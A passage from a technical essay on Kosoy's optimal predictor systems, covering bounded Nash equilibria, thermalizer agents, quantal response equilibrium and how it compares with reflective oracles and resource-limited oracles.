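By Corollary 2, both gains approach zero, so both probabilities approach one half. The players' choices vary even though neither player tries to randomize. Near the equilibrium, heads and tails are worth almost the same, so tiny differences between the forecasts determine each choice, and these differences vary with the advice and the time index.

### A game with a hidden bit

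With many inputs, a bounded Nash equilibrium can look nothing like an equilibrium of the individual games. The following game is an illustration and does not come from Kosoy's post. Two players each choose 0 or 1. The input determines a bit $b(x)$, which is 1 for half of the inputs. Player 1 wins if

$$a_1 \oplus a_2 = b(x),$$

where $a_1 \oplus a_2$ is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ. Otherwise player 2 wins. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. When $b(x) = 0$ this is matching pennies, and when $b(x) = 1$ it is matching pennies with the roles reversed.

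We assume that no program within the players' budgets guesses $b(x)$ correctly with probability noticeably above one half, even with advice. According to *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, this assumption rules out any bit that a program could compute on nearly all inputs in quasi-polynomial time, even if the program needs advice of polylogarithmic length (at most a fixed power of $\log k$).

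Suppose both players always choose 0. Player 1 then wins when $b(x) = 0$ and player 2 wins when $b(x) = 1$, so each wins half the time. If player 1 switches to a strategy $A$ while player 2 stays with 0, player 1 wins exactly when $A(x) = b(x)$. To gain noticeably, player 1 would have to guess the bit noticeably better than chance, which no program in the class can do. Player 2 would have to choose the opposite of $b(x)$ noticeably more than half the time, which is equally hard. Neither player can gain noticeably, so always choosing 0 is a bounded Nash equilibrium.

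Yet for no input is it a Nash equilibrium of the game at that input. Whichever player loses would have won by choosing 1. The only Nash equilibrium at each $x$ is for both players to choose 0 and 1 with probability one half. This is also a bounded Nash equilibrium of the whole game, but the two differ in what they would be worth to a player that could somehow compute $b$. The table gives player 1's average payoff:

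| | Player 1 always chooses 0 | Player 1 chooses $b(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 always chooses 0** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Player 2 chooses at random** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Knowing the bit raises the payoff from 1/2 to 1 against an opponent that always chooses 0, and a program that got the bit right on 60 percent of inputs would gain 0.1. Knowing the bit doesn't raise the payoff at all if the opponent randomizes. The definition of bounded Nash equilibrium treats both cases alike because it considers only alternative programs that cannot compute the bit.

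Both equilibria can come from optimal predictor systems. If every forecast is exactly 1/2, the two actions tie and the players randomize. If each predictor instead adds $1/(j+1)$ to its forecast for action 0, action 0 always has the higher forecast, so both players always choose it. This raises that forecast's squared error by only about $1/(j+1)^2$. According to *Reflection with optimal predictors*, the error class contains even $1/(j+1)$, so these predictors are also optimal. The players behave differently in the two systems even though the forecasts are almost identical at large time indices.

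### Players with unequal budgets

Corollary 2 allows each player its own resource function $\varphi_i$. A player with a larger $\varphi_i$ has a guarantee against stronger opponents, and its error bound shrinks faster. A player with a small $\varphi_i$ may face opponents that use far more time than it has, but because it receives advice, its predictor is still optimal within its own limits.

In the hidden-bit game, suppose that player 1's rivals now have enough time to compute $b$ but player 2's do not. Always choosing 0 is no longer an equilibrium, because player 1 would gain 1/2 by choosing $b(x)$. But if player 1 always chose $b(x)$, player 2 would lose with 0 and win with 1 on every input. Player 2 could forecast this without knowing the bit, and would switch to 1.

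Player 1's extra computing power gives it no advantage in any bounded equilibrium of this game. Whatever player 1 does on a given input, exactly one of player 2's actions wins, so one of the two constant strategies, always 0 or always 1, wins at least half the time. Both need little enough computation to be among player 2's rivals, so by Corollary 2 player 2 gets at least 1/2 minus a vanishing amount. The same argument applies to player 1, and since the two payoffs add up to 1, both are close to 1/2.

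This depends on the game. If each player's payoff depended only on whether it guessed $b(x)$ correctly, the stronger player would get close to 1 and the weaker one 1/2.

### Slow convergence and random time limits

The guarantee converges more slowly for players than for predictors. With $\epsilon = 1/2$, both losses in Corollary 1 are of order $\varphi(k)^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, they fall to 0.1 when $\varphi(k) = 100$. If the largest time index must also stay below $2^k$, so that no player has time to try every $k$-bit string, then $\log k$ must exceed $100 \log\log k$. For large inputs, this first holds at about $2^{996}$ bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Players may come close to equilibrium on much smaller inputs, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

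It is also odd that a player that could use $2^{256}$ steps draws its time index by lottery, and half the time gets one no larger than the length of its input. The lottery is needed because optimality, in the sense used here, concerns a weighted average. If a player always used its largest index, its predictor could do badly at that index for every problem size.

*Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* defines an error class whose members must be small at every time index from $t_\psi(k)$ upward, for each resource function $\psi$ no larger than $\varphi$. If predictors were optimal with respect to this error class, players could always use the largest index and would not need the lottery. But the post applies this stricter condition only to the random examples from which a predictor learns, and the predictor it constructs is still optimal only on average.

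A player could draw its time index only from those above $t_{\varphi^{1-\epsilon}}(k)$. It would then always have enough time to match a rival with that budget, and the loss of order $\varphi(k)^{-\epsilon}$ would disappear. The excluded indices carry a vanishing share of the weight, so the average error over the remaining ones would still tend to zero. Kosoy does not do this, but her proof seems to work with little change. The player would still choose at random among the larger indices, and the loss of order $\varphi(k)^{-1/2}$ would remain.

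Paul Christiano, who helped introduce reflective oracles, commented that he found the theorem statements in *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* quite hard to follow. He thought the construction was doing roughly the right thing but that a cleaner formalism should be possible. He also asked whether Theorem 1 keeps the strategy sets constant while the players' computing resources grow. Kosoy replied that this was more or less right, except that Theorem 1 has only one player and the game appears in Corollary 2.

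The complaint is fair, since just stating what a player can gain takes a problem size, a time index, a resource function and an error class. But the main argument needs little of this. Theorem 1 holds for any error class that meets the three basic conditions, and its proof uses only the orthogonality lemma and the fact that the maximizer is a bounded program. The resource functions and the double-logarithmic weights are used in the existence theorem and in the step from equal time to a smaller budget. If someone found a simpler error class for which optimal predictor systems still existed, Theorem 1 would apply to it unchanged.

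## Thermalizers, and when deterministic advice is enough

A small change in one forecast can reverse a maximizer's choice. Kosoy also studies agents whose choices shift gradually as forecasts change, which she calls thermalizers. They take actions that look better more often, but never rule any action out. Thermalizers reach an equilibrium much like that of the maximizers, and their predictors often don't need random advice.

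### Free utility

A thermalizer has a temperature $T > 0$. If its forecast for action $a$ is $P(a)$, it takes that action with probability

$$\theta(a) = \frac{2^{P(a)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b 2^{P(b)/T}.$$

Raising an action's forecast by $T$ doubles its weight. With forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 and a temperature of 0.1, the weights are $2^8 = 256$ and $2^6 = 64$, so the thermalizer chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. As $T$ falls to zero, the thermalizer turns into a maximizer, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly at random.

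This rule is optimal for an agent that values randomness as well as utility. The entropy of a choice rule $\rho$ is $H(\rho) = -\sum_a \rho(a)\log\rho(a)$. It is zero if the rule always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, if all actions are equally likely. Such an agent maximizes free utility, which is expected utility plus $T$ times the entropy. The name comes from statistical physics. Wolpert explains in *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game* that when all players share one utility function and one temperature, free utility is essentially an approximation to a physical system's free energy.

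To compare the thermalizer with another rule $\rho$, we need the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(\rho\,\|\,\theta) = \sum_a \rho(a)\log\frac{\rho(a)}{\theta(a)},$$

which is zero if the two rules are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose for now that the forecasts equal the true utilities $u(a)$. Then $\log\theta(a) = u(a)/T - \log Z$. Substituting this into the divergence and multiplying by $T$ gives

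$$T\log Z = \mathbb{E}_\rho[u] + T H(\rho) + T D(\rho\,\|\,\theta).$$

The left side does not depend on $\rho$. If $\rho$ is the thermalizer's own rule, the divergence vanishes, so $T \log Z$ is the thermalizer's free utility. Any other rule falls short of it by exactly $T$ times the divergence. For the example:

| Choice rule | Expected utility | $T$ × entropy | Free utility | $T$ × divergence |
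|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermalizer (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.072 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Always the better action | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.032 |
| Each action half the time | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.032 |
| Always the worse action | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.232 |

### The equilibrium inequality

Kosoy's Theorem 2 extends this to an agent that has only forecasts. If the forecasts come from optimal predictors, the thermalizer's free utility, computed from the true utilities, is at least that of any rival program of the same class, up to a small error. As in the proof for maximizers, the forecast for what a bounded program picks is right on average, so true utilities can replace predicted ones on both sides of the comparison.

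A thermalizer draws some advice and coin flips and applies its rule to the forecasts they produce. Its overall behaviour is an average over these draws, which may differ from the result of applying the rule to the average forecasts. Suppose that at $T = 0.1$ the better action leads by 0.4 on half the draws and ties on the rest. The thermalizer then takes it with probability 0.94 on the first half and 0.5 on the rest, which averages to 0.72. Applying the rule to the average lead of 0.2 would give 0.8.

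This discrepancy is small for an optimal predictor, because the uniqueness theorem implies that its forecasts barely vary from run to run. Kosoy shows that the divergence between two thermalizers' choices is at most the sum of the differences between their forecasts, divided by $T$. Free utility multiplies the divergence by $T$, so the temperature cancels and this part of the error bound does not get worse as the temperature falls.

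Corollary 3 extends the result to a thermalizer that draws its time index at random and a rival with a smaller budget, and Corollary 4 extends it to games. The players' choices again define a reflective system, which has an optimal predictor system by the general existence theorem. Each player $i$ may have its own temperature $T_i$, which may vary with the problem size as long as it stays bounded. For every rival strategy $A$ with resource function $\varphi_i^{1-\epsilon}$, there are positive constants $C$ and $c$ such that

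$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[u_i(x,s_i(x),s_{-i}(x)) + T_i H(s_i(x))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_x\big[u_i(x,A(x),s_{-i}(x)) + T_i H(A(x))\big] - C\varphi_i(k)^{-c}.$$

This is the maximizers' inequality with free utility in place of utility. It converges more slowly because the bound in Theorem 2 involves a fourth root instead of the square root in the maximizers' bound. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires $\varphi_i(k) = 10{,}000$ rather than 100.

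### What a thermalizer gives up

The same inequality limits how much ordinary utility a thermalizer loses. Entropy lies between zero and $\log_2 |A_i|$, where $|A_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s actions. The rival's entropy term is therefore at least zero, and the thermalizer's is at most $T_i \log_2|A_i|$. Moving both terms to the right side gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[u_i(x,s_i(x),s_{-i}(x))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_x\big[u_i(x,A(x),s_{-i}(x))\big] - T_i\log_2|A_i| - C\varphi_i(k)^{-c}.$$

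With two actions and a temperature $T$ of 0.1, the player loses at most 0.1 plus the vanishing term. In the example it loses 0.04, which is close to the true worst case, since the loss with two actions and exact forecasts never exceeds about $0.4T$.

More actions make the problem worse, because many worse actions can together outweigh the best one. Suppose one action beats each of 1,024 others by $8T$. Its weight is 256 times that of any single alternative, but the alternatives together have four times its weight. The thermalizer therefore takes the best action one time in five and loses $6.4T$ on average. The bound is about $10T$.

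So at a fixed temperature, thermalizers play an approximate Nash equilibrium with respect to bounded rivals, and the error doesn't vanish as the problems grow. If the temperatures fall to zero as $k$ grows, so does the extra loss, and thermalizers play a bounded Nash equilibrium in the same sense as maximizers.

### Removing the randomness from the advice

To remove the randomness, we can start with an optimal predictor system that uses random advice. While these predictors are in place, every function to be predicted is fixed, so each has an optimal predictor with deterministic advice. We then replace all the old predictors with these new ones.

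By the uniqueness theorem, each new predictor makes nearly the same forecasts as the one it replaces. Replacing the predictors also changes the functions being predicted, but if the change is small, the new predictors are still nearly optimal. For example, if a function changes by 0.01 on average, a rival predictor's advantage in squared error grows by at most 0.02.

With maximizers, the functions can change a lot. Suppose two maximizers play matching pennies with forecasts that vary slightly around 1/2 from one advice string to the next, so that each shows heads half the time. The replacement for the first player's predictor might forecast 0.5001 for heads and 0.5 for tails at every time index. Its forecasts are almost as accurate as the original's, but the first player now always shows heads. Heads is then worth 0 to the second player and tails is worth 1, so the second player's forecasts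 of 1/2 are badly wrong.

Maximizers don't need random advice in every game. In matching pennies, predictors that forecast exactly 1/2 need no advice, because the players then break the tie at random. But the replacement argument does not work for maximizers in general.

For a thermalizer at $T = 0.1$, the same difference of 0.0001 raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to only about 0.5002, so the second player's forecasts of 1/2 are still almost right.

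### The Hölder condition

A function is Hölder-continuous if moving its input a distance $d$ changes its output by at most $c\,d^\alpha$, for some constants $c$ and $\alpha$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$. Kosoy uses a version for reflective systems. Take two lists of predictors, and let $D$ be the average squared difference between their forecasts, over predictors, inputs, coin flips and time indices. The mean squared change in each function must then satisfy

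$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_n(x,\pi) - f_n(x,\tilde\pi))^2\big] \le c_k D^\alpha + \delta_k,$$

where $\delta_k$ shrinks at least as fast as some power of $1/\varphi(k)$. The factor $c_k$ may grow with the problem size, but no faster than $\varphi(k)^{\alpha/2-\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon > 0$.

By Theorem 3, every reflective system with finitely many functions that meets this condition has an optimal predictor system with deterministic advice. The proof is the replacement argument. The limit on $c_k$ comes from the uniqueness theorem, which implies that two optimal predictors for the same function have an average squared difference $D$ of order $\varphi(k)^{-1/2}$. Then $D^\alpha$ is of order $\varphi(k)^{-\alpha/2}$, and multiplying this by the largest allowed $c_k$ gives $\varphi(k)^{-\epsilon}$, which tends to zero.

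*Reflection with optimal predictors* has an earlier version of the theorem in which the factor cannot depend on $k$ and the functions depend only on each predictor's average forecast over its coin flips. Thermalizers that get colder as $k$ grows meet neither condition, because the factor increases as the temperature falls and a thermalizer reacts to the forecast from each run, not to the average over runs.

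### How cold the players may be

Theorem 4 shows that thermalizers meet the new condition if they share a resource function $\varphi$ and

$$\frac{1}{T} = O\big(\varphi(k)^{1/4-\epsilon}\big)$$

for some $\epsilon > 0$. To see where this comes from, suppose that one player's predictor changes while the others stay the same. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between that player's old and new choice probabilities for a given input, time index and set of coin flips, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The expected utility of any other player's action changes by at most the average of $\Delta$, since utilities lie between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds $\Delta^2$ by half the divergence, and the divergence is at most the sum of the forecast differences divided by $T$. With $|A|$ actions, the mean squared change in the function is therefore at most

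$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\big[D(\theta\,\|\,\tilde\theta)\big] \le \frac{|A|}{2T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|P-\tilde P|\big] \le \frac{|A|}{2T}\,D^{1/2},$$

where $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the choice probabilities under the forecasts $P$ and $\tilde P$. The last step holds because an average absolute difference is at most the square root of the average squared difference. Changing the players' predictors one at a time extends the bound to all of them.

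The exponent $\alpha$ is thus 1/2, and $c_k$ is proportional to $1/T$. Since $c_k$ may grow no faster than $\varphi(k)^{\alpha/2-\epsilon}$, $1/T$ may grow no faster than $\varphi(k)^{1/4-\epsilon}$. Two optimal predictors typically differ by about $\varphi(k)^{-1/4}$, the square root of $D$. The temperature has to stay well above this difference so that replacing one predictor with the other hardly affects the player's choices.

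Any constant temperature meets the condition, because $\varphi$ grows without bound. The temperature may also fall to zero as slowly as $\varphi(k)^{-1/5}$. In that case the loss of $T\log_2|A_i|$ vanishes too, so every distributional game has a bounded Nash equilibrium among players with fixed advice, provided they share a resource function. The coins these players flip when choosing an action replace the random advice that maximizers use.

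The players share one $\varphi$ because the disturbance from replacing a predictor depends on the resource function of the player who uses it. Suppose the second player's $\varphi_2$ is the logarithm of the first player's $\varphi_1$. Changing the second player's advice may then shift the first player's target by some power of $1/\varphi_2$. That shift can be larger than any positive power of $1/\varphi_1$, so the first player's predictor might no longer meet its guarantee. To prevent this, each player's resource function must be at least as large as every other player's, which is possible only if they are all equal.

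Theorem 3 gives no method for finding the fixed strings, and the players' strings still have to match. In the left-right game, the players earn 1 for going the same way. Suppose $T = 0.3$. If the opponent goes left with probability 0.8, left is worth 0.6 more than right. This is twice the temperature, so left has four times the weight of right, and the player also goes left with probability 0.8. Both players going right with probability 0.8 is a second solution, and both choosing each side half the time is a third. Above a temperature of about 0.35, only the third solution remains, so the players can't end up in different solutions, but they go the same way only half the time.

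### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists had already used this choice rule to model people. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) had players choose probabilistically based on expected utilities and assume the others do the same. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point of this process. In the most common version, the logit QRE, each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is its expected utility against the other players' actual behaviour. This is the thermalizer's rule with $\lambda = (\ln 2)/T$, so a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 6.9.

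Wolpert describes the logit QRE as a set of strategies in which each player maximizes its own free utility, given the strategies of the others. Brouwer's theorem is enough to prove that a logit QRE exists, because soft responses are a continuous function of the other players' strategies. McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that as the error goes to zero, logit QREs approach Nash equilibria and, in all but exceptional games, single out one of them. Kosoy's theorems contain no such selection rule.

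The two models differ in where the mistakes come from. A QRE adds random errors to players' correct expected utilities. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that these errors may stand for factors the model leaves out, such as costs of processing information or other things the player cares about. Kosoy's players make mistakes because their forecasts are limited, and the temperature adds more randomness.

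A thermalizer and a QRE differ when a player earns 1 for correctly guessing a bit that no program within its budget can predict better than chance. In a QRE with $T = 0.1$, the player responds to the true payoffs, so it guesses correctly with probability 1024/1025. A thermalizer with an optimal predictor forecasts a payoff close to 1/2 for either guess, so it is right about half the time. In a game that requires no hard computation, such as matching pennies with the same payoffs at every problem size, the two models agree in the limit, because Corollary 4 and the identity for free utility imply that the divergence between a thermalizer's choices and the exact logit response shrinks to zero at any fixed temperature.

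### What experiments with people support

Suppose the first player in matching pennies earns 1 when both show heads but only 0.25 when both show tails. The second player still earns 1 when the coins differ. In Nash equilibrium, the first player still shows heads half the time, because that keeps the second player indifferent. The second shows heads with probability 0.2. In a logit QRE with $T = 0.1$, these probabilities are about 0.58 and 0.24, so the first player does respond to the higher reward for heads.

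QRE has often described laboratory behaviour better than Nash equilibrium. Haile and colleagues list successful applications to auctions, bargaining, coordination games and the traveller's dilemma. Westveld and Hoff (2010) fitted a QRE model to students' play of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. The model fit better when the players' errors could change with experience.

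However, a good fit can be weak evidence for QRE. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors may have any distribution with mean zero, independent across actions, QRE can match any behaviour in which every action has positive probability. Suppose a player chooses between actions worth 0.4 and 0.5, and takes the worse one nine times out of ten. QRE reproduces this exactly if the player overrates the worse action by 0.15 with probability 0.9 and underrates it by 1.35 otherwise, since these errors average to zero. So behaviour in a single game can't refute QRE unless the researcher restricts the errors in advance.

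Even the mild assumption that players take the better action at least as often as the worse one rules out 85 percent of all possible pairs of probabilities in the modified matching pennies. The first player must show heads at least half the time, and the second between 20 and 50 percent of the time. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* also uses an asymmetric matching pennies game to show that QRE strongly restricts the data without assuming a particular formula, as long as choices satisfy four simple axioms.

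The logit formula with a single temperature is a much stronger assumption, and it has failed some tests. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber could not fit asymmetric two-by-two games with the same parameter for both players and proposed a separate parameter for each. Wolpert argues that people almost never play exact logit mixtures, so enough data would rule out every logit QRE.

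Differences between people can also make a fitted temperature misleading. Suppose half of a population always takes the better of two actions and the other half picks at random, so 75 percent of choices are right. If the actions differ by 0.2, the fitted temperature is about 0.13. If they differ by 0.4, it is about 0.25, even though nobody has changed how they choose. *Quantal Response* cites experimental evidence that error rates vary between people, and *Homogeneity Bias* argues that models of choice should allow for this variation.

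If people chose with a fixed temperature, they would also make fewer mistakes when the stakes rise. In the example with utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, doubling all payoffs would raise the probability of the better action from 0.8 to 0.94. But Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) describe experiments in which larger payoffs did not significantly change the results. They take this to suggest that people depart from Nash equilibrium because the games are difficult, not because the incentives are weak. A maximizer with poor forecasts would also make the same choices after all payoffs doubled, because its forecasts would double and stay in the same order. These results therefore fit forecasting errors better than a fixed temperature, but they don't show that people forecast as well as their computing power allows.

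## Predictor systems compared with reflective oracles

Kosoy describes optimal predictor systems as bounded counterparts of reflective oracles. In both constructions, a fixed-point theorem yields mutually consistent forecasts, and players who act on them reach an equilibrium. Most of the details differ:

| | Reflective oracle | Optimal predictor system |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does this program output 1 with probability above $p$? | What is the value of this function at input $x$? |
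| **Accuracy** | Always right, but may answer at random in a tie | No rival of the same class has a noticeably lower squared error on average |
| **Randomness** | The oracle's answers in ties | The advice, the coin flips and the choice of time index |
| **Shared or separate** | One oracle for all players | One predictor per player, with advice drawn independently from matching distributions |
| **Fixed point** | A table of probabilities for all queries and programs, by Ky Fan's version of Kakutani's theorem | Distributions over short programs, by the Kakutani-Glicksberg-Fan theorem |
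| **Equilibrium** | Nash equilibrium | Bounded Nash equilibrium |

The two fixed-point theorems are really one theorem under two names. What differs is the space to which it applies.

### Where the two agree and where they part

The liar machine, which forces the oracle to answer with a fair coin, has a close counterpart in a reflective system with a single function, which is 1 if its own predictor forecasts less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. As in the copy-and-invert example, forecasts in steps of 0.01 leave the predictor indifferent between 0.49 and 0.50. Random advice takes the place of the oracle's coin, leading the predictor to forecast 0.49 with probability 0.495 and 0.50 with probability 0.505.

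Predictors fill the same role as a reflective oracle, but they may not approximate its answers when those answers are hard to compute. Suppose the bit $b(x)$ in the hidden-bit game comes from a one-way function. A program that tries every possible string will eventually find the bit, so a reflective oracle has to answer correctly about that program. Players with an oracle can therefore find $b(x)$ on every input, and they play the Nash equilibrium of each individual game. An optimal predictor may forecast 1/2 every time, which is off by 1/2 on every input.

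Christiano thought predictor systems might be better to work with than reflective oracles, because any new complications would be real phenomena that the oracle's simplifying assumptions had hidden.

An oracle also seems more general. It answers every query, so an agent can use it in a new game, whereas an optimal predictor system belongs to one reflective system, and adding a player may change the advice that everyone else needs. But the existence theorem in *Reflection with optimal predictors* allows infinitely many functions, so one system could apparently include every program that halts with probability 1 no matter which predictors are in place. Such a program almost certainly halts after reading finitely many entries in the list of predictors, which satisfies the continuity condition. The resulting system would cover nearly as much as an oracle, but each program would still need its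 own distribution over inputs, and the forecasts would be good only on average.

### Can predictors produce every equilibrium?

Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. In her posts, Kosoy proves that predictor systems yield equilibria, but not that every equilibrium comes from a predictor system.

If the payoffs are the same for every input and problem size, the converse is easy to prove. Given any Nash equilibrium, we can use each player's advice to draw an action with that player's equilibrium probabilities. The predictor forecasts the true equilibrium utility of every action, except that it rates the drawn action about $1/(j+1)$ above any tied actions. Each player then takes the drawn action, so they play the equilibrium. The forecast errors are too small for any rival to improve on the forecasts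 noticeably. In the left-right game, this produces all three equilibria.

When payoffs or strategies can depend on the input, the converse fails in general. Suppose the players of the left-right game both go left when $b(x) = 1$ and right when $b(x) = 0$. They always meet, so this is a Nash equilibrium at every input and a bounded Nash equilibrium. A reflective oracle can produce this equilibrium because it can select a different solution for each input. Players with optimal predictors cannot produce it, because they would have to compute $b(x)$, which no program within their budgets can guess.

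A converse could therefore hold only for equilibria that the players have time to carry out. For these, a similar adjustment seems to work. In equilibrium, the forecast for the action a player chooses can't on average be far below the highest forecast among that player's actions, or the player would gain by switching to the action with the highest forecast. Raising the chosen action's forecast to equal the highest therefore changes the forecasts only slightly. This is a sketch, and a proof would also have to deal with small time indices, at which the players don't have time to compute their strategies.

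### How computable is a reflective oracle?

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable.

Wyeth and colleagues call a function estimable if a program can take an input and a desired precision and return the function's value to at least that precision. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. The program need not indicate how close its current guess is. For example, whether a given program halts is a limit-computable question. A second program can guess that the first never halts, start running it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while it remains "never halts", nobody can tell whether it is final.

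The algorithm of Leike and colleagues lists all queries in a fixed order and builds the oracle's table in stages. At stage $k$, the table covers the first $k$ queries, and each entry is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. To test a table, the algorithm runs each machine in these queries for $k$ steps and takes the oracle's answers from the table. If a machine hasn't finished, or calls the oracle on a query not yet in the table, that run counts as having no output. The algorithm also allows for rounding. A table passes if it meets the reflection conditions for the output probabilities counted so far.

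If a table passes, the algorithm looks for an extension that also passes and has finer entries and one more query. If there is none, it backtracks and changes an earlier choice. Each table has only finitely many extensions, and rounding the entries of any reflective oracle gives an infinite sequence of tables that pass. The search therefore returns to each stage only finitely many times, and its tables converge to a reflective oracle.

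Convergence has no usable time bound. At stage 10 there are already more than $10^{30}$ possible tables. If a machine runs for a billion steps and then outputs 0, a table that gives the wrong answer about it can keep passing until stage one billion.

No program can compute how long to wait, either. If one could, a machine could run the search long enough to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle returns 1 when asked about that same machine. It could then output 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. Because the machine is deterministic, a reflective oracle must return 1 about it with probability 0 or 1, and an error of 1/3 is too small to confuse the two. The machine would then output the opposite of what the oracle's answer implies, a contradiction. By the same argument, no reflective oracle is estimable.

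Leike and colleagues prove that no method of deciding whether programs halt works with every reflective oracle. For example, suppose we ask the oracle about a machine that runs a program and then outputs 1. The oracle returns 1 if the program halts, but it may also return 1 if the program runs forever, because the machine then has no output. With a halting oracle, one can compute their limit-computable reflective oracle to any precision, by checking whether the current guess will ever change by more than a given amount.

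Wyeth and colleagues point out that not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. There are only countably many programs, but uncountably many ways to assign outputs to machines that never halt.

Leike and colleagues also show that every computable game with finitely many players, even an infinitely long one, has limit-computable equilibrium strategies. A player with limited time could run the search for as long as possible and act on the current table, but with no guarantee that it is close to the final one. Separate agents could share an oracle by running the same search and stopping at the same stage, which would give them the same table. If one stops earlier, its table may contain choices that the other has since abandoned.

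### Oracles for short-running programs

Alex Appel, who wrote *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* with Kosoy, took a more direct approach in *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*. He kept the oracle but required it to be right only about programs that finish quickly.

Requiring the oracle to be right about every program that takes a number $n$ and runs in time polynomial in $n$ doesn't work, because a program can gain more time with each call. Let $M$ be any program that eventually halts, and let $T$ be a program that runs $M$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ finishes, $T$ returns its output. Otherwise, $T$ asks the oracle whether $T$ outputs 1 when given $2^n$, and returns the answer. Writing down $2^n$ is quick, since in binary it is a 1 followed by $n$ zeros. $T$ therefore runs in polynomial time, so the oracle has to be right about it.

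Starting from $n = 10$, the first call allows $M$ 1,024 steps and the next allows $2^{1024}$. With more calls, the limit eventually exceeds any halting time, so the oracle reveals $M$'s output however long $M$ takes to halt. No computable oracle can do this for every program that halts, because $M$ could be a program that computes the oracle's answer about $M$ and then outputs the opposite.

Appel solves this by capping the whole chain of calls. Given an increasing function $f$, once the first program has its $n$, every program it asks about, directly or through other programs, must keep its running time and the length of its queries below $f(n)$. If a program exceeds the cap, the oracle may return anything. With $f(n) = n^2$ and $n = 10$, the cap is 100 steps, so $T$'s first call no longer has a guaranteed answer. Only finitely many queries fit under the cap. Appel argues that an equilibrium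 among them exists and that the oracle is computable.

In his Theorem 1, he claims that, up to a constant factor in the cap, a program with the oracle can solve in time about $f(n)$ any problem that an ordinary program can solve with $f(n)$ cells of memory. The program with the oracle simulates a few steps of the ordinary program, writes the resulting memory state into a query, and asks the oracle about a program that continues from there. That program does the same, and the final answer comes back along the chain. With 100 cells of memory, the original computation might take around $2^{100}$ steps, but each program in the chain simulates only a few of them.

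Theorem 2 covers nondeterministic computation, which succeeds if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. A program can make these choices with random bits, and a single query then shows whether its probability of accepting is above zero. The threshold in the query must be slightly above zero, because the oracle could answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. With 20 random bits, an accepting sequence has a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, so a threshold of $2^{-21}$ works. The theorem requires that $f$ be quick to compute.

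Appel called these results very preliminary and wrote that he had worked them out in about two hours. Commenters found the proof of Theorem 1 unclear and thought the existence proof was not rigorous, although they expected it to work. They also asked for formal statements and for an upper limit on what programs with such an oracle can compute.

The existence claim looks sound. If we stop every program at the cap and give a fixed answer to any query that is too long, finitely many queries remain and each program makes a bounded number of calls. The construction by Fallenstein and colleagues, which turns a finite set of queries into a game, then gives a suitable oracle. A full proof of Theorem 1 would have to show, among other things, that the queries don't grow from one link of the chain to the next, since the chain may have very many links.

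Even if all the proofs are correct, the cap limits only the programs that the oracle answers about, not the computation needed to produce the answers. There are about $2^{101}$ possible queries of at most 100 bits, and filling in the table means finding an equilibrium among all of them.

With a large enough cap, players could also use the oracle to invert a one-way function by asking whether any solution starts with a 0, fixing the first bit, then asking about the second, and so on. They would then know the hidden bit, so Appel's oracle removes the uncertainty about hard computations that optimal predictors are meant to capture.

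### What the players get for free

For inputs of 1,024 bits, a reflective oracle can give a separate answer about each of the $2^{1024}$ inputs, and the player uses no computing time to get them. A predictor gets one advice string for all the inputs. At a time index of about a million, the string might be 30 or 60 bits long, and the predictor has to compute everything else within its computational limits. In this respect, Kosoy accurately describes predictor systems as bounded.

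For many games, a program could compute the advice in advance. Suppose the payoffs, input distributions and resource functions are computable, and each problem size has finitely many inputs. The players' choices at a given size then depend on finitely many predictors, so an exhaustive search over finely spaced probability distributions would find advice close enough to a fixed point. But with $\log k = 16$ and $\varphi(k) = 2$, each player has about $2^{256}$ time indices, each with its own distribution over programs, so the search would take vastly more computing power than the players have.

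The part of a reflective oracle's table that a single finite game needs is also computable, though no program can compute the complete table. The oracle model leaves out the computation needed to find an answer. The predictor model counts all the computation that players do during the game, but someone has to solve the whole system of forecasts beforehand and give the players matching advice.

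## Other definitions of equilibrium under limited computation

Kosoy did not think the idea of a bounded Nash equilibrium was entirely new. Cryptographers and economists had already defined equilibria for players with limited computing power. Their definitions differ from hers in which alternative strategies a player can switch to, how much the player may gain by switching, and whether computation reduces the player's payoff.

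### Polynomial-time rivals in cryptography

In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator usually draws the players' moves and tells each player only its own. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed how two players with limited computing power can do without the mediator. Their example is the game of Chicken:

| | Second gives way | Second dares |
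|---|---|---|
| **First gives way** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
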